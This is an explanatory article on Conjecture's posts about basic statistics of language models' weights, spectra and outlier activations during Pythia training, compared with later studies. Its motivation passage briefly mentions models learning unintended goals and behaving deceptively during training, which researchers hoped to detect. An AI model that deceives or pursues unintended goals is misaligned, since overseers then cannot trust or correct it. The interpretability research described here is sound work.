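# Beren Millidge's Conjecture posts on basic facts about language models during training

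## What the posts measured, on which models, and why

*Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) is the second of three blog posts by Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, on simple statistics of language models' internals. A language model predicts how a text continues, using millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted automatically during training, a little after each batch of text. Developers can read every one of these numbers and still not know how together they produce an answer. Interpretability research tries to explain this, usually by picking out one small mechanism inside a model and working out what it does. Conjecture's researchers instead plotted the numbers in bulk and looked at the resulting shapes.

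The first post, Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, came out on 4 January 2023 and covers fully trained GPT-2 models, which OpenAI released in 2019. The second followed on 21 February and applies the same kinds of measurement to the Pythia models, which EleutherAI developed and saved at regular points during training. Conjecture later addressed readers' questions about the second post in an addendum.

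Beren Millidge wrote or co-wrote all three posts, although Conjecture's website credits the first two only to the company. Eric Winsor seems to have co-written only the first, which is also listed on Winsor's user page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The second post includes Winsor among the people thanked for comments. Millidge was Conjecture's Head of Research from September 2022 to May 2023 and managed four researchers and two interns, who worked mainly on interpretability. Millidge came to Conjecture from postdoctoral work in computational neuroscience at Oxford, and left to co-found the safety organisation Apollo Research and then the AI company Zyphra.

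Conjecture presented the first post as part of an experiment in publishing short pieces quickly alongside its longer research. Readers' comments then shaped the later posts. One reader objected that the curves in the first post were less Gaussian (less like the standard bell curve) than its headings claimed, and Conjecture agreed. Another pointed out that Pythia, unlike GPT-2, came with copies saved during training, and suggested looking at how the statistics change. Publishing quickly also meant that the first post contained only a few example plots, and Conjecture asked readers to trust that the rest looked similar. It kept the code for that post private because it depended on the company's internal systems. A reader of the second post noticed mislabelled axes in one set of graphs. For the second post and the addendum, Conjecture put the full set of plots in a public repository.

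The work was meant to help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Conjecture hoped that understanding models' internals better would let researchers track goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that fits the training examples but differs from the intended one elsewhere. It also hoped to detect deceptive behaviour during training and perhaps edit it out. Conjecture did not attempt any of this in the posts. In the first post, it conceded that basic statistics "cannot be meaningful 'explanations' for network behaviour" on their own. It claimed only that they narrow the plausible theories of how a model works, and that surprising statistics suggest what to study next.

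For example, we can check whether neural tangent kernel theory fits a model by looking at the distribution of its weights, without knowing what any particular weight does. In its simplest form, the theory describes networks so wide that training hardly moves any single weight. If the distribution of a real model's weights has a different shape at the end of training than at the start, the theory is probably a poor guide to that model.

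### Inside a transformer

Weights are the numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the intermediate results that the model computes from its weights and a particular text, so they vary with the text. A gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the prediction error would change if that weight rose slightly. During training, an optimizer (Adam, in Pythia's case) uses the gradient to adjust every weight slightly in a direction that should lower the error. One round of these adjustments is called a step, or update. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved after some step. It doesn't include activations or gradients, so a researcher who wants those has to run text through each checkpoint.

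GPT-2 and Pythia are both transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Pythia 160M uses 768 numbers per token. That vector is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each token. The stream then passes through a stack of blocks, 12 of them in Pythia 160M, and every block reads from it and adds something to it. In GPT-2 one block works like this:

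1. LayerNorm rescales the vector before the block uses it. It subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each dimension by a learned gain and adds a learned bias.
2. The attention part multiplies the rescaled vector by the QKV weights, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the scores into shares that sum to one, and averages the values in those proportions. This is the only place in the block where information moves between tokens.
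3. The attention output matrix maps that average back into the residual stream, and the model adds the result to what was already there.
4. After a second LayerNorm, the MLP treats each token separately. Its input matrix widens the vector, a nonlinear function acts on every entry, and its output matrix narrows the vector again. The model adds this result to the stream as well.

After the last block, a final LayerNorm and an unembedding matrix (which Conjecture calls the "de-embedding") convert the stream into a score for every possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) covers this material in more detail, along with techniques for interpreting such models.

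Pythia's blocks differ from GPT-2's in one respect that matters for the results. Leaving LayerNorm aside, and writing *x* for the residual stream, a GPT-2 block computes

*y* = *x* + attention(*x*), and then *x*(next) = *y* + MLP(*y*).

A Pythia block computes both parts from the same input:

*x*(next) = *x* + attention(*x*) + MLP(*x*).

*Basic facts about language models during training* abbreviated the GPT-2 version to *x* + MLP(attention(*x*)). This is slightly inaccurate, because GPT-2's MLP receives the whole stream with attention's contribution added, not just that contribution, but the intended contrast with Pythia still holds. In GPT-2, even the first MLP receives vectors that attention has already mixed with information from earlier tokens. Pythia's first MLP receives only the embedding of a single token, so its output depends only on which token that is, and it acts as an extension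 of the embedding matrix. Conjecture used this to explain why Pythia's first block (block 0) often behaved unlike all the others, a pattern it had not seen in GPT-2.

EleutherAI used the parallel layout at every size so that small and large models would share one design. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, noted that developers of the largest models were adopting the layout for efficiency, but that the usual advice was against it below 2.7 billion parameters. Pythia also has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, whereas GPT-2 uses one matrix for both.

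### What Conjecture plotted

For GPT-2, Conjecture drew histograms of the weights in each kind of matrix, of the activations in the residual stream, and of gradients. It took each gradient from a single piece of text because averaging over a batch could have changed the histogram's shape. It compared the weight norm, or overall size, of each matrix from the first block to the last. It also computed each matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches different directions of its input, ordered from largest to smallest. It looked for the same patterns in text by measuring how tokens vary together across 100,000 sequences from the Pile, a large public collection of English text.

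The second post animates the same plots for Pythia, with one frame per checkpoint. It also measures changes during training, such as how far each matrix has moved from its starting point and when the token embeddings settle. Conjecture also tracked the directions that a matrix stretches most. It listed the 20 tokens most associated with each direction at every checkpoint and compared those lists with the ones from the finished model.

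### The Pythia suite

This second set of measurements could not have been made on GPT-2, because OpenAI released only the finished weights. EleutherAI, a collective of mostly volunteer researchers who build open language models, designed Pythia to provide weights saved during training as well. According to the EA Forum, most of Conjecture's founders and early staff had been members of EleutherAI. Pythia comes in eight main sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all models in a set were trained on the same text in the same order. Differences between sizes in a set therefore cannot be due to differences in the order of the training text.

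EleutherAI trained one set of models on the Pile and a second on a version with near-duplicate documents removed. According to Conjecture's addendum, the second post used the deduplicated set. Those models trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly one and a half passes through the 207 billion left after deduplication. One reader had asked whether the findings would hold for models with different random starting weights, and proposed comparing the two sets as an easy test. Conjecture compared their plots by eye. This is a reasonable check that the findings do not depend on the exact training text, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of starting weights, because Conjecture did not show that the paired models started from different weights.

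The second post covers the five smallest model sizes. Conjecture had started on the larger ones, but loading 142 checkpoints of each took much longer. EleutherAI renamed the models on 20 January 2023, a month before the post appeared, but Conjecture kept the old names in its text and plots.

| Current name | Name in the posts | Blocks | Width of residual stream | Updates in the first release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
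| 70M | 19M | 6 | 512 | 143,000 |
| 160M | 125M | 12 | 768 | 71,500 |
| 410M | 350M | 24 | 1,024 | 71,500 |
| 1B | 800M | 16 | 2,048 | 143,000 |
| 1.4B | 1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 71,500 |

The old names were inconsistent. "19M" and "800M" exclude the embedding and unembedding matrices, while the other three names include one of the two. The current names include both. Also in January, EleutherAI replaced a model that was smaller than intended because of a typo.

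### The first release and its relabelled steps

The last column of the table shows a less obvious problem, an inconsistency in how the models were trained. Conjecture used Pythia v0, the first release, which EleutherAI replaced with a retrained version on 31 March 2023. According to the corrections appendix of Biderman and colleagues' paper, the 70M and 1B models processed about 2 million tokens per update, while the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models processed about 4 million. Those three therefore needed only half as many updates as the other two to get through the same text.

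EleutherAI saved the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models every 500 updates and then renamed the files to match the other models' files. Its repository notes, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *EleutherAI/pythia*, give the example of the 1.4B model, whose "step1000" file holds the weights after update 500. So "step 20,000" of these three models is their 10,000th update.

The labels do keep the amount of text comparable across models. At checkpoint 20, labelled step 20,000, every model has read about 42 billion tokens. Conjecture reported several changes at around this checkpoint across the sizes it studied. If those changes depended on a fixed number of updates, they should have come at later labels in the three models with the larger batches. Changes at about the same label fit better with a dependence on the amount of text read or the fraction of the run completed.

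Conjecture knew that v0 had inconsistencies and warned readers that different configurations had affected the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each update during training. According to the appendix, only the 6.9B and 12B models had the schedule mismatch, and neither was among the five in the post. Those five differed in batch size. One of Pythia's designers commented under the post that the inconsistencies should have no impact on its findings. Biderman and colleagues later repeated all the experiments from their own paper on the retrained models and confirmed their conclusions, but that check did not cover Conjecture's measurements.

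The missing early checkpoints are a more serious limit. When EleutherAI retrained the suite, it added a checkpoint at step 0, which holds the random weights before any training, and ten more from step 1 to step 512. In v0, the first checkpoint was labelled step 1,000, and EleutherAI's older model card on Hugging Face lists 143 evenly spaced checkpoints from there. (Conjecture counted 142 and did not explain the difference.) Yet the second post reports how far weights moved from their initial values "at checkpoint 0".

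Conjecture's "checkpoint 0" was most likely the checkpoint labelled step 1,000, not the true initialization. Conjecture could in principle have rebuilt the random starting weights from EleutherAI's training code, but it described only a sweep through the released checkpoints. By step 1,000, each model had read 2.1 billion tokens and made 1,000 updates, or 500 in the three models with larger batches. If so, the distances in the post are measured from a partly trained model. The histograms that "begin" Gaussian show the weights after those updates, and anything that happened earlier is missing from the data.

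The designer who commented on the second post called it exactly the kind of work EleutherAI had hoped Pythia would make possible. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, linked to Conjecture's first post in its list of technical research directions it wanted to fund. Researchers have also continued to use Pythia to study training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked the geometry of activations through the training of Pythia models from 160M to 12B.

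## The shape of the weights: Gaussian, logistic or neither

Conjecture's first post reported that GPT-2's weights are "nearly Gaussian" and, unlike its activations, have no outliers. Its example was the input matrix of the MLP in block 5 of GPT-2 medium. Conjecture found the result surprising. Sums of many independent quantities tend towards a Gaussian, which could explain Gaussian activations, but a weight is not obviously a sum of anything. The weights may have stayed close to their Gaussian starting values, or the many small updates to each weight may have been nearly independent, so that their total came out Gaussian whatever the starting point.

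One reader wrote that exponential decay fitted some of the published curves well and a Gaussian did not. Another recommended the logistic distribution as a better model of activations. *Basic facts about language models during training* placed GPT-2's activations between the Gaussian and the logistic. It then applied this finding to the weights too, although most of the discussion had concerned activations.

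Both distributions are bell-shaped, and on an ordinary histogram they are easy to confuse. They differ mainly in the tails, where the logistic falls off as e^(-|x|) and the Gaussian as e^(-x²). One block of Pythia 160M has 768 × 2,304 QKV weights, about 1.77 million. If the two distributions have the same standard deviation, the expected numbers of extreme weights are:

| Distance from the mean | Gaussian | Logistic |
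|---|---|---|
| More than 3 standard deviations | 4,800 | 15,300 |
| More than 4 | 110 | 2,500 |
| More than 5 | 1 | 400 |
| More than 6 | 0 | 70 |

### Pythia's weights, component by component

In Pythia, the shape of the weight distribution depends on the matrix. According to *Basic facts about language models during training*, the QKV weights start out Gaussian and become logistic rather suddenly at about step 20,000 in every model size studied. The MLP weights make the same change within the first few thousand steps. The attention output matrix stays mostly Gaussian throughout, and Conjecture could not explain why.

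Conjecture suggested that the logistic might be "in some sense the ideal distribution for the weights", and that starting from Gaussian weights might suit text poorly because word frequencies roughly follow a power law. The attention output matrix is evidence against this, as Conjecture acknowledged, since it is trained on the same text as the others. The speed of the change is weak evidence that the logistic is ideal, because it shows that early updates produce the new shape easily, but not that the shape helps the model.

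Gradients change in a similar but milder way. In GPT-2 they looked highly Gaussian, apart from a few outliers. In Pythia 160M, the gradients of the MLP output weights start out Gaussian. They then slowly narrow while their tails lengthen, and become logistic at about step 20,000, when several other statistics in the posts also change.

To check the shapes more carefully, Conjecture drew quantile-quantile plots, which sort the weights and plot each one against the value expected at that rank under a chosen distribution. If the distribution fits, the points form a straight line. If the weights have heavier tails than the distribution, the points bend away from the line at both ends. The largest of the 1.77 million QKV weights above would lie about 4.9 standard deviations from the mean if the weights were Gaussian, and about 7.9 if they were logistic, which would put it well above the line on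 a Gaussian plot.

The plots also cast doubt on describing the weights as logistic. Most of the weights looked Gaussian, but the tails were heavier than those of a logistic distribution or even a fitted power law. QKV weights had the strongest outliers, and MLP weights developed theirs slowly. In the comments, Millidge reported that Gaussian, logistic and power-law curves all fitted poorly, and that more flexible formulas had caused numerical problems.

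Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, measured the shape of the weights more precisely in the retrained Pythia models. For each matrix, Ding took the absolute values of the weights, dropped the largest tenth and the smallest tenth, and fitted a Weibull distribution, which has one parameter for scale and one for shape. With this fit, Gaussian weights give a shape parameter of 1.205, and logistic weights would give about 1.16. At the end of training, the typical MLP or attention output matrix had a shape parameter between 1.184 and 1.203 at every size from 70M to 6.9B. For QKV matrices it was between 1.05 and 1.18, with the lowest value in the 70M model.

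Ding's result supports Conjecture on the QKV and attention output matrices but not on the MLP. The middle of the MLP distribution stays nearly Gaussian, which agrees better with Conjecture's own quantile-quantile plots than with its statement that MLP weights turn logistic within a few thousand steps. Some of the discrepancy could arise because Conjecture used Pythia v0, which predates the retraining.

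The tails, however, fit neither curve. Ding found that in a typical block of the 70M, 160M, 410M and 1B models, the largest weight was roughly 7 to 11 times the 99th percentile, compared with about 2 times for a Gaussian and 3 for a logistic. In Pythia 70M, Ding saw one of these extreme weights emerge during training. Nothing stood out at step 1, but by step 5,000 a single weight had reached about 1.0, nearly ten times the 99th percentile, and it ended training at 1.2. The best short answer for Pythia is therefore "neither", because most weights are close to Gaussian, though less so in the QKV matrices, but a handful are far too large for either distribution.

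Pythia's QKV weights may have heavy tails partly because Pythia stores queries, keys and values in one matrix, and a mixture of Gaussians with different widths has heavy tails. Ding saw this effect when pooling the MLP and attention output weights of Pythia 70M at step 1. Each kind of matrix was still Gaussian, but the pooled weights scored 1.153, about what a logistic would give. Mixing is probably not the whole explanation, because in models that store queries and keys separately, those matrices still aren't Gaussian and typically score between 0.76 and 1.16.

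One commenter had suggested trying Student's t-distribution, which has heavy tails when its parameter ν is small and approaches a Gaussian as ν grows. At ν = 9 it has the same excess kurtosis as a logistic, 1.2. Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Students*, fitted it to about 30 finished networks to find a better four-bit number format for storing weights. It fitted most of them better than a Gaussian. GPT-2 averaged ν = 2.04, which is very heavy-tailed and far from "nearly Gaussian". For OPT-125M, a Meta model about the size of GPT-2 small, the averages by component ranged from 5.7 for the MLP output matrices to 13.8 for the value matrices, so the logistic describes some of its components fairly well.

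Averages over a whole model can hide such differences. Dotzel and colleagues estimated ν = 6.8 for Llama-2-7B, which is clearly non-Gaussian. *WaterSIC* (2026) examined the same model by component and found a nearly perfect Gaussian fit for the MLP, value and attention output matrices. The heavy tails must then come largely from the query and key matrices. *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) described pretrained weights in general as Gaussian and conjectured that a few important values are hidden in Gaussian noise from training. That would fit the MLP matrices better than the query and key matrices.

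### How far the weights moved

Conjecture took the new shape of the QKV histogram as evidence against neural tangent kernel theory. An unchanged histogram would not be evidence for the theory, however, because weights can move a long way without changing the histogram, as they did in the attention output matrix. Ding compared 360 matrices from five Pythia models at step 0 and at the end of training. In 347 of them, the change had a larger norm than the initial matrix. The attention output and MLP output matrices ended almost at right angles to their initial values, with median cosine similarities of 0.03 to 0.09.

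For Pythia, these numbers also rule out the idea that trained weights look Gaussian because they stayed near their starting values. In the 1B model, the typical attention output weight grew more than sevenfold, so the starting values can account for less than 2% of the final variance. Nearly all of the Gaussian shape must come from the accumulated updates. That favours Conjecture's other suggestion, that many weakly related updates add up to a Gaussian. On this view, the queries and keys are the weights that need explaining. Ding listed several possible causes, including the way Adam scales its updates, but did not test them separately.

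These measurements don't refute the theory's theorems, which concern a limit of infinite width and a particular scaling of the initial weights. EleutherAI also started the output matrices at very small values, which makes their relative movement look larger. Still, the measurements put Pythia well outside the regime the theory describes. In a comment on the second post, one of Pythia's designers agreed that the results seemed to contradict some of the theory's assumptions, but wondered whether they might fit Tensor Programs. This is Greg Yang's theory of wide networks, which also covers limits where a network keeps learning new features. Millidge, who understood those proofs to assume Gaussian limits, was unsure.

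### Singular value spectra

A histogram doesn't show where each weight sits in its matrix, so shuffling the weights leaves it unchanged even though the matrix no longer does anything useful. Singular values depend on the arrangement, so they can reveal structure that a histogram misses.

The singular values of a large matrix of independent random entries follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. If the matrix has *m* rows and *n* columns, with *m* no larger than *n*, and its entries have standard deviation σ, nearly all singular values lie between σ(√*n* − √*m*) and σ(√*n* + √*m*). For a random 768 × 2,304 matrix, this range is about 20σ to 76σ, so the matrix stretches no direction more than four times as much as any other.

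Trained GPT-2 matrices look very different. When Conjecture plotted each singular value against its rank on logarithmic axes, the points followed a nearly straight line, which indicates a power law, and then dropped off sharply at the end. The drop suggests that the matrices don't fully use all their dimensions.

A power-law spectrum is evidence that a matrix's entries depend on one another, but it reveals little about the shape of their histogram. The Marchenko-Pastur law holds for independent entries of almost any distribution with finite variance, so a matrix of independent logistic weights would obey it too. Conjecture's conclusion that the weights were less Gaussian than their histograms suggested therefore does not follow from the spectrum.

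Conjecture suspected that the power law in the weights comes from the training text. It measured how tokens vary together in the Pile, which gave a matrix of about 50,000 × 50,000. The spectrum of this matrix was a very clear power law, and Conjecture thought it likely that the weights reflect it, though it noted that the two power laws were not the same. The frequencies of individual tokens also roughly follow a power law, which would produce a similar spectrum even if the tokens were unrelated to each other, so the match at most suggests that the weights reflect how tokens vary together.

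Pythia is another reason for doubt, because its weight matrices end up with different spectra despite being trained on the same text. In *Basic facts about language models during training*, the MLP spectrum takes on a power-law shape by the earliest checkpoints and then changes little, while the attention output spectrum stays close to that of a random matrix. In the QKV weights, some blocks develop a few singular values far above the rest, and these continue to grow late in training. The blocks that do this differ between model sizes.

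Later studies found much the same. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) tracked Pythia from initialization and found that the attention output matrix stays closer to the Marchenko-Pastur law, while the value weights develop large outliers late in training. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) followed one MLP layer in Pythia models from 160M to 2.8B and found similar dynamics at each size, with a minority of singular values growing large. *Diffract* (2026) studied other models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. The spectra of their attention heads were forming a power-law tail after 20 billion tokens, and by 100 billion they also had outliers and several narrow peaks. The MLP spectra stayed closer to a plain power-law tail.

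Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the timing in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models and divided each spectrum by its total, so that only its shape mattered. In GPT-2 small, the shape changed quickly for about 1,000 steps, while the loss (the prediction error) fell from about 10 to 4. After that, it changed about a hundred times less per step, although the weights kept moving. They suggest that this happens because weight norms grow, so an update of a given size changes the matrix's proportions less. They proved a version of this for a one-layer model whose norms always increase, which is a strong simplification.

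Conjecture's observations also belong to an older line of research. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) describes how Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney sorted trained matrices into phases. The phases run from a random-looking spectrum, to one with a few separate spikes, to a fully heavy-tailed one, possibly followed by a collapse in rank. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) reports that a heavy-tailed version of the Marchenko-Pastur law often fits trained networks, and that the shape of the spectrum strongly predicts performance. *Diffract* treats a power-law tail as necessary but not sufficient for better performance.

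### Products of Gaussian matrices

In the addendum, Conjecture considered the architecture, rather than the text, as the possible source of the shape. It plotted histograms of singular values for a middle block of the 1B model and found far more values near zero than in a random Gaussian matrix, and a much longer tail. It then looked for a simple random process that would produce the same distribution.

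Suppose that each block of a network multiplies its input by a random Gaussian matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. With two blocks, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the output is the input multiplied by

(1 + *x*₂)(1 + *x*₁) = 1 + *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₂*x*₁.

The four terms are the four routes through the network: past both blocks, through either one alone, or through both. With *D* blocks there are 2^*D* routes, as in the expansion of (1 + *x*)^*D*. A single Gaussian matrix has a Marchenko-Pastur spectrum, but a product of several does not. Multiplying the matrices compounds their effects, so some directions become very long while others nearly vanish. Conjecture simulated such products with 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, and the result looked most like the trained weights at depths of around 10 to 20. The 1B model has 16 blocks. Conjecture hoped that such comparisons might reveal a network's "effective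 depth", the average number of blocks on the routes that matter most.

The match was judged only by eye, and the hypothesis lacks a mechanism. The simulation describes what a whole untrained network does to its input, and it isn't clear why training would make one weight matrix resemble that. Conjecture did predict from the hypothesis that later blocks would have more Gaussian spectra, because fewer multiplications separate them from the output. In the 1.4B model, this roughly held for the MLP output and attention output matrices, but not for the matrices that read from the residual stream, whose spectra stayed about the same or became heavier-tailed towards the end of the network.

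We can also check what the hypothesis implies for individual weights. Each entry of a product of Gaussian matrices is a weighted sum of *n* Gaussian numbers, where *n* is the width. If the weights in that sum were fixed, the entry would be exactly Gaussian. Only random variation in their overall size makes the tails heavier, and in a wide matrix this variation is small. For a product of *k* independent *n* × *n* matrices, the excess kurtosis of an entry is

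3[(1 + 2/*n*)^(*k*−1) − 1].

With *k* = 16 and *n* = 1,024 this comes to about 0.09, against 1.2 for a logistic distribution. Reaching 1.2 would take more than 170 matrices. The shorter routes in the sum don't help, because their entries are even closer to Gaussian. The hypothesis may therefore account for spectra, but it cannot explain heavy tails in the distribution of individual weights. It fits the MLP matrices best, since they combine a heavy-tailed spectrum with a mostly Gaussian histogram, but it doesn't produce their few extreme weights.

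For wide matrices the formula is close to 6(*k* − 1)/*n*, so the result depends mainly on depth divided by width. A commenter on the first post had pointed Conjecture to Roberts and Yaida's *Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, where the same ratio controls how far a network departs from Gaussian behaviour.

### Starting from the final distribution

If training always leads to the same distribution of weights, it might make sense to initialize models with that distribution. One of Pythia's designers offered to retrain some of the smaller models this way. Another commenter pointed out that this didn't require a formula for the distribution, since researchers could sample from the histogram of a finished model's weights, or shuffle those weights, and then train on different text.

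The commenter said that if the new model trained much more slowly or not at all, something would be badly wrong with the current understanding or the training setup. If it trained at the usual speed, the distribution would be a side effect of learning. If it trained much faster, the distribution would matter in its own right, and developers might be able to drop some of the tricks that keep early training stable. Millidge expected a small gain, with fairly low confidence. Millidge thought the first steps mostly fit the general scale and shape of the data, so a better start could skip some of them, but the longer phase in which the model forms its important representations would benefit little.

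An earlier experiment on image classifiers gives some reason for pessimism. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) took networks at step 500 or 2,000, shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps every layer's histogram exactly the same, and continued training. The shuffled networks did no better than ones restarted from their original random weights, so the benefit of early training came from how the weights were arranged. However, the networks were heavily pruned, and they measured final accuracy, while Millidge's prediction was about speed.

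The results for transformers are more mixed. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) shuffled the weights of pretrained transformers within each layer before training them on new tasks. The precise structure generally mattered, but language modelling and sorting were more robust to shuffling and seemed to benefit partly from the size of the weights alone. *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022) kept only the mean and standard deviation of each pretrained matrix and drew new random weights to match. For three kinds of synthetic pretraining, this recovered 78%, 85% and 97% of the full pretrained model's performance on MTOP, a test of turning spoken-style requests into structured commands.

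Much of the possible gain may therefore come from starting each matrix at the right scale, without copying the shape of its histogram. Most of the weights in Pythia's MLP and attention output matrices end up about as Gaussian as they began, so there is little shape to copy there anyway. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to the commenters' proposal. It pretrains language models from random weights that imitate the scale and rough spectral shape of each layer in finished models. It doesn't reproduce the full distribution and relies mainly on one random seed, so it can test whether those features make a useful starting point but can't settle whether the exact final distribution would.

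## Outlier dimensions in the residual stream

An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream whose values are far larger than the rest across many tokens and blocks. A heavy-tailed distribution alone would not produce one, because if every activation were an independent draw from it, the largest value would usually appear in different coordinates for different tokens. A massive activation, by contrast, is a single value hundreds or thousands of times the layer's median, usually at the first token of a text or at a delimiter such as a full stop. Massive activations also occur in a few fixed dimensions, so a study that records only the largest activation, as Conjecture's did for Pythia, can easily confuse them with outlier dimensions.

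In its first post, Conjecture animated the first 64 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream for the first 64 tokens of a text, with one frame per block. Two dimensions were outliers, one positive and one negative, and they stayed the same from token to token and block to block. Setting the outliers to zero had a large effect on the loss, but Conjecture gave no figures and did not know the mechanism.

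The LayerNorm parameters had outliers too. In block 5 of GPT-2 medium, the gains centred on about 0.45, and most of the unusual ones were near zero, which nearly removes those dimensions before the block uses them. Conjecture suspected that these outliers were linked to the outlier activations. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found such a link in a 51-million-parameter model of their own. At the layer with the largest activation, the eight largest dimensions had gains between 0.65 and 0.84, compared with a median of about 1.25.

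Other researchers had already described such outliers. Kovaleva and colleagues' *BERT Busters* (2021) tracked outlier LayerNorm parameters through a pretraining run of BERT, an earlier Google model. Dettmers and colleagues' LLM.int8 paper (2022) dealt with outlier dimensions because they make it hard to run a model in 8-bit numbers. One huge value stretches the scale and leaves little precision for the other values. A reader pointed Conjecture to that paper and added that the developers of GLM-130B, a Chinese model, had reported no outliers.

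### Growth and decline during training

According to *Basic facts about language models during training*, the residual stream of Pythia 160M changes within a few thousand steps from a roughly Gaussian distribution to a sharp peak with a long tail of outliers. Conjecture then plotted the largest absolute activation in each block on a random batch from the Pile. This maximum rose quickly and then slowly declined, and the pattern was consistent across model sizes.

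The peak was later and much higher in the 160M model than in the 70M model, and the decline was gentler. Conjecture took the higher peak as a hint that outliers grow with model size. The later peak is harder to interpret, because at the same checkpoint label, the Pythia v0 160M model had made half as many updates as the 70M model.

The outliers are small in the first blocks, reach full size by blocks 2–3, stay about the same through the middle of the network and shrink again in the last few blocks. By the end of training, the final block's largest activation is almost back to an ordinary level.

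Conjecture concluded that outliers must build up over many steps rather than come from a single extreme gradient, because the tails of the gradients were much closer in size to those of the weights than to those of the activations. The gradient histogram is weak evidence for this, because Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent size before using it. But that division also keeps a weight from moving much further than the learning rate in one step, which is a better reason to accept the conclusion. In their 51M model, McClendon and colleagues found that the weights writing to the largest dimension grew gradually, roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

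Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, measured the course of massive activations across nine Pythia sizes, from 14M to 12B. At each checkpoint they ran ten text sequences through the model and divided each layer's largest activation by its median. They then fitted one curve per layer:

*f*(*t*) = *A* e^(−λ*x*) log(*x*) + *K*, where *x* = γ*t* + *t*₀.

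Here *t* is the training step. The logarithm produces the rise, the exponential can bend it into a decline, and *K* is the level at which the ratio would eventually settle. Across 188 layers, the mean R² was 0.984, so the curve accounted for about 98% of the variation over training. The trajectories are therefore smooth, but the formula came from trying several curves and does not explain them. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also tried to predict the five parameters from a model's architecture. They predicted the final level *K* well (R² of 0.85 on held-out layers) but had almost no success with γ (R² of 0.06), which strongly affects when the peak comes.

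Their curves qualify Conjecture's account, because the ratio peaks early only in the shallow and deep layers, usually within the first 60,000 steps. In the middle layers it is still rising when training ends. In Pythia 1B, for instance, layers 1 to 3 and 16 peak early, while layers 4 to 15 keep climbing. Conjecture had described a similar rise and fall in 2023, although Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues believed that nobody had recorded the early peak before.

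Both results can be right, because Conjecture plotted an absolute maximum and Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues plotted a ratio to the median. In one layer of the 51M model, McClendon and colleagues saw the ratio climb steadily to about 400. The largest activation had peaked near step 20,000, but the median was falling faster. In Pythia 410M, the largest dimensions themselves rose and then declined mildly between step 16,000 and the end of training, as Conjecture's plots would suggest.

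Weight decay causes at least part of the decline. McClendon and colleagues took the 51M model near its peak and continued training it with and without weight decay. The median activation kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also decreased. The largest activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it levelled off rather than falling. In separate runs, stronger weight decay made it peak earlier and lower, with a height roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the decay strength.

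At the usual weight decay setting, the weights behind the outlier kept growing while its activation declined, so the decline did not come from weight decay shrinking those weights. McClendon and colleagues could not say what caused it.

### Accident, scratch space or function

Conjecture suggested that the outliers might be numerical accidents. In one version of this idea, floating-point rounding favours keeping very large and very small values in separate coordinates. About three weeks after the second post, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, published a test of the idea in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They started from the observation that a transformer has little reason to treat any coordinate as special. Blocks read and write the residual stream through full matrices, so if the whole stream is rotated and the matrices are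 adjusted to match, the model computes the same function. Large features should therefore spread over many coordinates.

In a trained model with 200 million parameters, such rotations changed the loss by less than a different random seed would. Elhage and colleagues also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. These models learned as well as the ordinary model, but their residual streams had no outliers. If rounding made special coordinates useful, the rotated models should have done worse.

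The first post also suggested that outlier dimensions are scratch space, where blocks leave temporary or useless values. A commenter objected that zeroing useless values should do little harm. This objection is reasonable but not decisive. LayerNorm divides the whole vector by its standard deviation, so removing one huge entry makes all the others larger in the output, which could hurt the model even if no block used the outlier. A better argument against scratch space is that massive activations barely change from one text to another, while temporary results should depend on the text. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also cite earlier work in which replacing massive activations with their average value preserved the model's performance.

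In the second post, Conjecture leaned towards the view that the outliers serve a function. It argued that if the network can control so precisely where they appear and disappear, they are in some sense "deliberate". *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) supports the observation about control. In Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has 64 parts if attention and MLP parts are counted separately, the fourth part writes the massive activations into the stream, and the 62nd cancels them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. But this kind of control does not require the outliers to have a purpose. Huge values would disturb the final prediction, so training would favour blocks that remove them even if they had begun as an accident.

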